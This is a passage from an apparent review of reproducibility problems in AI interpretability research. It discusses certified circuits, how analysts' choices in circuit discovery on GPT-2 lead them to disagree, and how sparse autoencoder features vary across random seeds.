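Anani and colleagues state that the method's decision on a certified edge stays the same after r edits, but the formula guarantees only that the edge keeps a majority of the votes. Suppose a method includes an edge unless one particular prompt is in the data. On a dataset without that prompt, the edge gets 100% of the votes. If someone adds the prompt and p is 60%, the edge gets 60%, which is still a majority but is below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain.

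The guarantee is also much weaker than agreement between halves. Reducing a dataset of 200 prompts to one of its halves takes 100 deletions. To cover that many edits with τ = 0.95, the method would have to delete 99.4% of the prompts each time, leaving about one prompt. A method that always returned the same circuit would receive a certificate for every edge.

Leaving out the uncertain parts made circuits smaller. On three tasks with GPT-2 small, certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were just as accurate. On photographs, certified circuits for a single class, such as crocodiles, recognized that class 95% of the time on average, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on this test, so the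 scores don't show that the circuits can tell classes apart.

### Different analysts, different circuits

Analysts who use the same prompts must still choose how to score edges, what to replace a normal signal with, how to measure the output and where to set the cut-off. Mahale tested how much these choices matter. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, and Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion.

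The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. It combined options from published software into 15,840 settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about its size and which layers matter most. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, compared with about 0.3% for random circuits of 200 edges.

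The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, made in 41% of settings, attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common, made in 28%, attributed it to the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared circuits with the same number of edges, the claims still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

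Making all analysts use the same option for one choice helped little:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to measure the output | 59.4% |
| How to score edges | 70.2% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

In the bootstrap results from Méloux and colleagues, which held the other settings fixed, changing the sample of prompts changed the circuits considerably. The last row doesn't contradict this, because when everything else varies, the other choices are enough to make most pairs differ.

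A split-sample check can't detect this kind of instability, because it uses the same settings on both halves. Two analysts with different settings might each see perfect agreement between the halves, even if one finds that the early layers matter and the other finds that the late layers do. To expose the problem, an analyst has to run several defensible settings on each half. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses variation in settings to choose edges, keeping only those that appear in all 25 configurations of an analysis. In its example, 2.5% of the edges met this test, and their average influence was about 70 times that of edges that appeared in only one configuration.

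Mahale also considered whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their different edges, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for the copying task. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This seems too strong for the larger circuits. About a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest ones were right 51% of the time, so they hardly performed the task. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy and 92% agreement. Kappa stayed below 0.05 because the circuits, though usually both right, made mistakes on different prompts. The circuits in the two studies also differed for other reasons, since Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts but kept the method fixed.

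The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale notes that results for larger models could differ in either direction. More than half of the settings produced no circuit that met the cut-off. One of the four ways of measuring the output accounted for 52% of the circuits that did, so the percentages depend partly on which settings produced those circuits.

### Features that depend on the random seed

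A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the tool behind some of the hypotheses about Diplomacy games, learns to rebuild the long list of numbers that makes up a network's activity at one word. It does this by adding together a few *directions*, or fixed patterns of activity, chosen from thousands. Each direction is a feature, and researchers describe it by the texts that activate it.

The main studies of sparse autoencoder (SAE) stability vary the random seed and keep the data fixed, so they measure only the instability that comes from training. This is like training a neural network twice on the same images and comparing the heat maps. SAEs trained on separate halves of the text would probably agree less. To separate the effect of the data from that of the seed, an analyst would again need two runs on each half.

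Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same text in the same order. An SAE has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding the language model's activity. For each set, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

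Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with 33,000 features shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear explanations, so a single SAE misses features that people could interpret. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

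### Agreement on a subspace but not on its features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About 52% of features were stable, meaning a similar direction reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many because these features were active less often. Many unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

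The unstable features still had something in common across runs. Together they covered nearly the same *subspace*, which is the set of all directions that one can build by combining them. In an invented example with three dimensions, two runs find these features:

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

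No feature from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature from the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the runs have no features in common. But both sets span the same subspace, so the runs differ only in how they divide it into features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable features from one run accounted for the unstable features from another run almost as well as for those from the first. They also built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The researchers caution that this shows one way unstable features can arise, and that others may arise differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two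 subspaces that large would overlap a lot by chance.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but comparing seeds revealed the problem, because few of the features reappeared when the SAEs were trained with another seed.

### Making features more consistent

The share of stable features depends heavily on the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older type had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it explained less of the variation in the network's activity: 83%, compared with 89% for the type in the main experiment, which uses a fixed number of features at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by building a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often across many SAEs. After brief further training, it explained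 nearly as much as an ordinary SAE. However, this method requires training all the other SAEs first.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. In Pythia-70M, the share of live features that matched across random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. If the same percentages apply there, the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features and that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty might do as well.

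### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match from a sparse autoencoder trained with a different random seed. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images, so the results may not carry over to language models.

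Li removed each feature from one layer and recorded how the network's final output changed, then did the same with its match. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. For example, a match that had the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
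| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the passes aren't due to chance.

In these three settings, every pair of features that passed had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both their detecting and rebuilding directions. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that level failed, so counting shared features by direction would have overstated how many had the same effect. Comparing what the two features added to the activity at their own layer, including where and how strongly they were active, predicted the result better than comparing their directions.

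Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. If two SAEs divide the same subspace differently, a combination might succeed where a single match fails. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs with less similar directions passed. Li didn't measure whether those features covered the same subspace. If they did, as the unstable features in GPT-2 nearly do, agreement on the subspace would not be enough to reproduce an individual feature's effect.
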